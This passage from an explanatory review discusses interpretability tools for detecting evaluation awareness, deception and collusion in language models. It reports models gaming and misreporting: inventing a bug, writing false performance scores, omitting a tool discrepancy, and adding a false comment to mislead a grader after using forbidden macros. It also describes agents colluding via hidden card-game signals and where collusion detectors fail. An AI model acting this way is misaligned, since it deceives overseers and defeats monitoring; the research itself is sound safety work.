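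Since nobody can observe what the model believes, both teams checked whether their measure moved in the expected direction when they changed the situation. They rewrote prompts from eleven evaluations to look more like real use. For example, a chemistry exam question became a message from someone who had just run the analysis in a lab. The lens score fell on all eleven, significantly on eight. The NLA rate fell or stayed the same on all eleven, though several of the differences were within the noise. But the rewriting also removed the exam format, so a detector that had learned only to recognise exam questions would pass this check too.

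In another check, the researchers steered Opus 4.6 towards or away from the idea of being tested, and both measures shifted accordingly. The steering directions came from the Opus 4.6 audit and are differences of means, like those of an ordinary probe. The evidence that these readouts detect awareness of a test therefore depends partly on a concept direction already built from contrasting prompts. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues acknowledge that a linear probe might pass the same checks, but they didn't include one in the comparison.

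The lens score also failed to separate some evaluations from ordinary use. Four of the 16 scored no higher than internal coding sessions, and six scored no higher than ordinary chats. The model may not have recognised these evaluations as tests, or its recognition may have had little to do with the words "fictional" and "simulation". Gurnee and colleagues present the score as a proof of concept and expect a longer word list to do better.

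### Words that sound like guilt

Some readouts seem to show that a model represents what it is doing as wrong. In one session, Opus 4.6 was asked to find a bug in an operating system's code, failed, and turned to inventing one. The lens gave "panic" at the comma where the model changed course and "fake" on the verb "add", before the model had written any word about deception. In another session, the model edited a file of performance scores instead of improving the system, and the lens gave "manipulation" as the model wrote the false values.

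The transcripts already show that the model did these things. The readouts add some evidence that it represented them as fake at the time, which makes an honest mistake less likely. Anthropic's June 2026 system card for Claude Mythos 5, a later model, similarly reports that interpretability analyses indicate the model is aware that its reckless or destructive actions are transgressive while it takes them.

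Such words can mislead an auditor into seeing a plan to conceal something. For example, a rigged calculator returned 492 for a sum whose answer is 491, and Opus 4.6 reported 491 without mentioning the discrepancy. In a case of this kind, the Jacobian lens gave "hiding" as the model called the tool and "secret" just after the wrong result came back. "Hiding" appeared before there was anything to conceal, and Gurnee and colleagues attribute it to the system prompt, which described tool calls as private.

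The NLA explanations mentioned deception only at the token where the model gave its answer. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore think that the model registered the mismatch but had not planned to deceive. They checked this with an attribution graph, which estimates how much each SAE feature contributes to an output. The model had worked out the sum before calling the tool, and a feature for numbers ending in 91 outweighed one for numbers ending in 92. It apparently relied on its own arithmetic. The NLA explanations helped suggest this account, but the researchers needed labelled directions, in this case SAE features, to test it.

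### Agents with orders to collude

*Multi-Agent Collusion and the J-Space* comes from outside the AI companies and uses models with public weights. Four copies of a model work on a task together, and in some runs two of them have private instructions to work against it. The correct answer is known because it is in those instructions.

In DeepSeek-V4-Flash, a model with 284 billion parameters, the lens's top ten words just before the reply included a word for misrepresentation, concealment or remorse in 86 of 100 colluding agents, compared with 33 of the same agents when given honest instructions. The difference is probably inflated because the study chose these words from those unusually common in the colluders' own readouts. Some of the words may also have come directly from the private orders.

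Remorse words showed the clearest contrast, appearing for 51 colluders and 3 honest agents. But these words included "apologies" and the Chinese for "sorry", which often begin refusals. The lens detects what a model is ready to output, so these agents may have been close to refusing the order rather than remorseful about following it.

The study also tested detectors that give each run a score for collusion. The supervised probes learned from labelled runs. The simplest alternative added up the lens scores for 18 words chosen in advance, such as "fraud", "secretly" and "signal". A third method, J-PACT, uses no list of suspicious words. It splits each agent's activation into a few token directions and looks for a pair of agents that share tokens more strongly with each other than with the other two. These are the average AUROCs over four models, in percent:

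| Detector | Ordinary collusion | Signals hidden in a card game | Agents with different roles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised probes | 99.3 | 99.9 | 72.9 |
| 18 chosen words | 74.5 | 100.0 | 65.2 |
| J-PACT | 92.1 | 99.1 | 51.9 |

The study presents J-PACT as useful where labels are unavailable, and 92.1% without labels is a strong result. In 99% of the ordinary collusion runs it detects, J-PACT points to either the two agents under suspicion or the other two. But it works only if honest agents have similar jobs. When one agent is a developer and the others are reviewers, for example, honest pairs share vocabulary too, and the method does little better than guessing.

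The probes were trained only on ordinary collusion, yet they separated the card-game runs almost perfectly. This is better than one might expect if probes only catch tactics that somebody has anticipated. The 18 words separated the same runs perfectly, partly because whoever chose them had anticipated such a tactic and included "signal" and "decode".

In the card game, one agent uses innocent remarks to tell another whether the card count is negative, neutral or "hot". The study swapped the receiver's token directions for "Negative" and "HOT" everywhere except at the position where it answers. With the swap at 1.25 times the strength of an exact exchange, the receiver read 57% of negative hands as hot, compared with 2% without the swap and at most 2% with random word pairs swapped.

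The random pairs are a good control, and they show that these two directions in particular matter. But a true exchange should also make the receiver read hot hands as negative, and this happened in none of the 42. The swap seems to have pushed the receiver towards "hot" more than it exchanged the two readings.

### Which methods developers use, and who checks them

Anthropic has used both concept directions and methods that read a model's internal state in words in its audits. Its system card for Claude Opus 4.6 lists activation oracles, attribution graphs and SAE features as practical tools, and the same audit used NLAs. *White-Box Interpretability*, a summary of Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview, describes SAE features, emotion directions and NLA explanations as parts of one toolkit.

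Researchers choose between the methods mostly by how much compute they need. According to *Section 4b*, a summary of another part of that card, an automated pipeline sampled transcripts during training and monitored SAE features for reward hacking, deception, awareness of being tested and distress. NLAs need too much compute for that, so researchers use them on individual transcripts that already look odd. In one case, Mythos Preview was told not to use macros (a kind of programming shortcut), used one anyway, and added a line to its code saying that it hadn't. The code alone showed that the line was false, but the NLA explanations suggested why it was there, describing it as a way to mislead a grader.

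Except for the collusion study, Anthropic did all of these audits on its own models. Outside researchers can't repeat them, because running a lens or a probe requires access to the activations. They can only try the methods on models with public weights, which may behave differently.

The tools aren't independent of each other either. *Construct validity of Claude Opus 4.8's system card* argues that the models that grade Claude's behaviour come largely from the same family, so they may agree because they share assumptions. The comparison of readouts for an automated investigator has a severe version of this problem, because Opus 4.6 was the model under study, the investigator and the basis of the NLA that supplied the answers treated as correct. The lens did modestly better than SAE features on four of the 18 claims and worse on one, but any errors the NLA made would affect those results.

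Even awareness that a model states openly is hard to measure consistently. *Claude Opus 4.8*, a commentary on that model's system card, notes that one of Anthropic's measures showed more of it than in recent models and another showed less. Anthropic thinks the second measure is wrong. Because this awareness is stated in the transcripts, someone can at least settle the disagreement by reading them.
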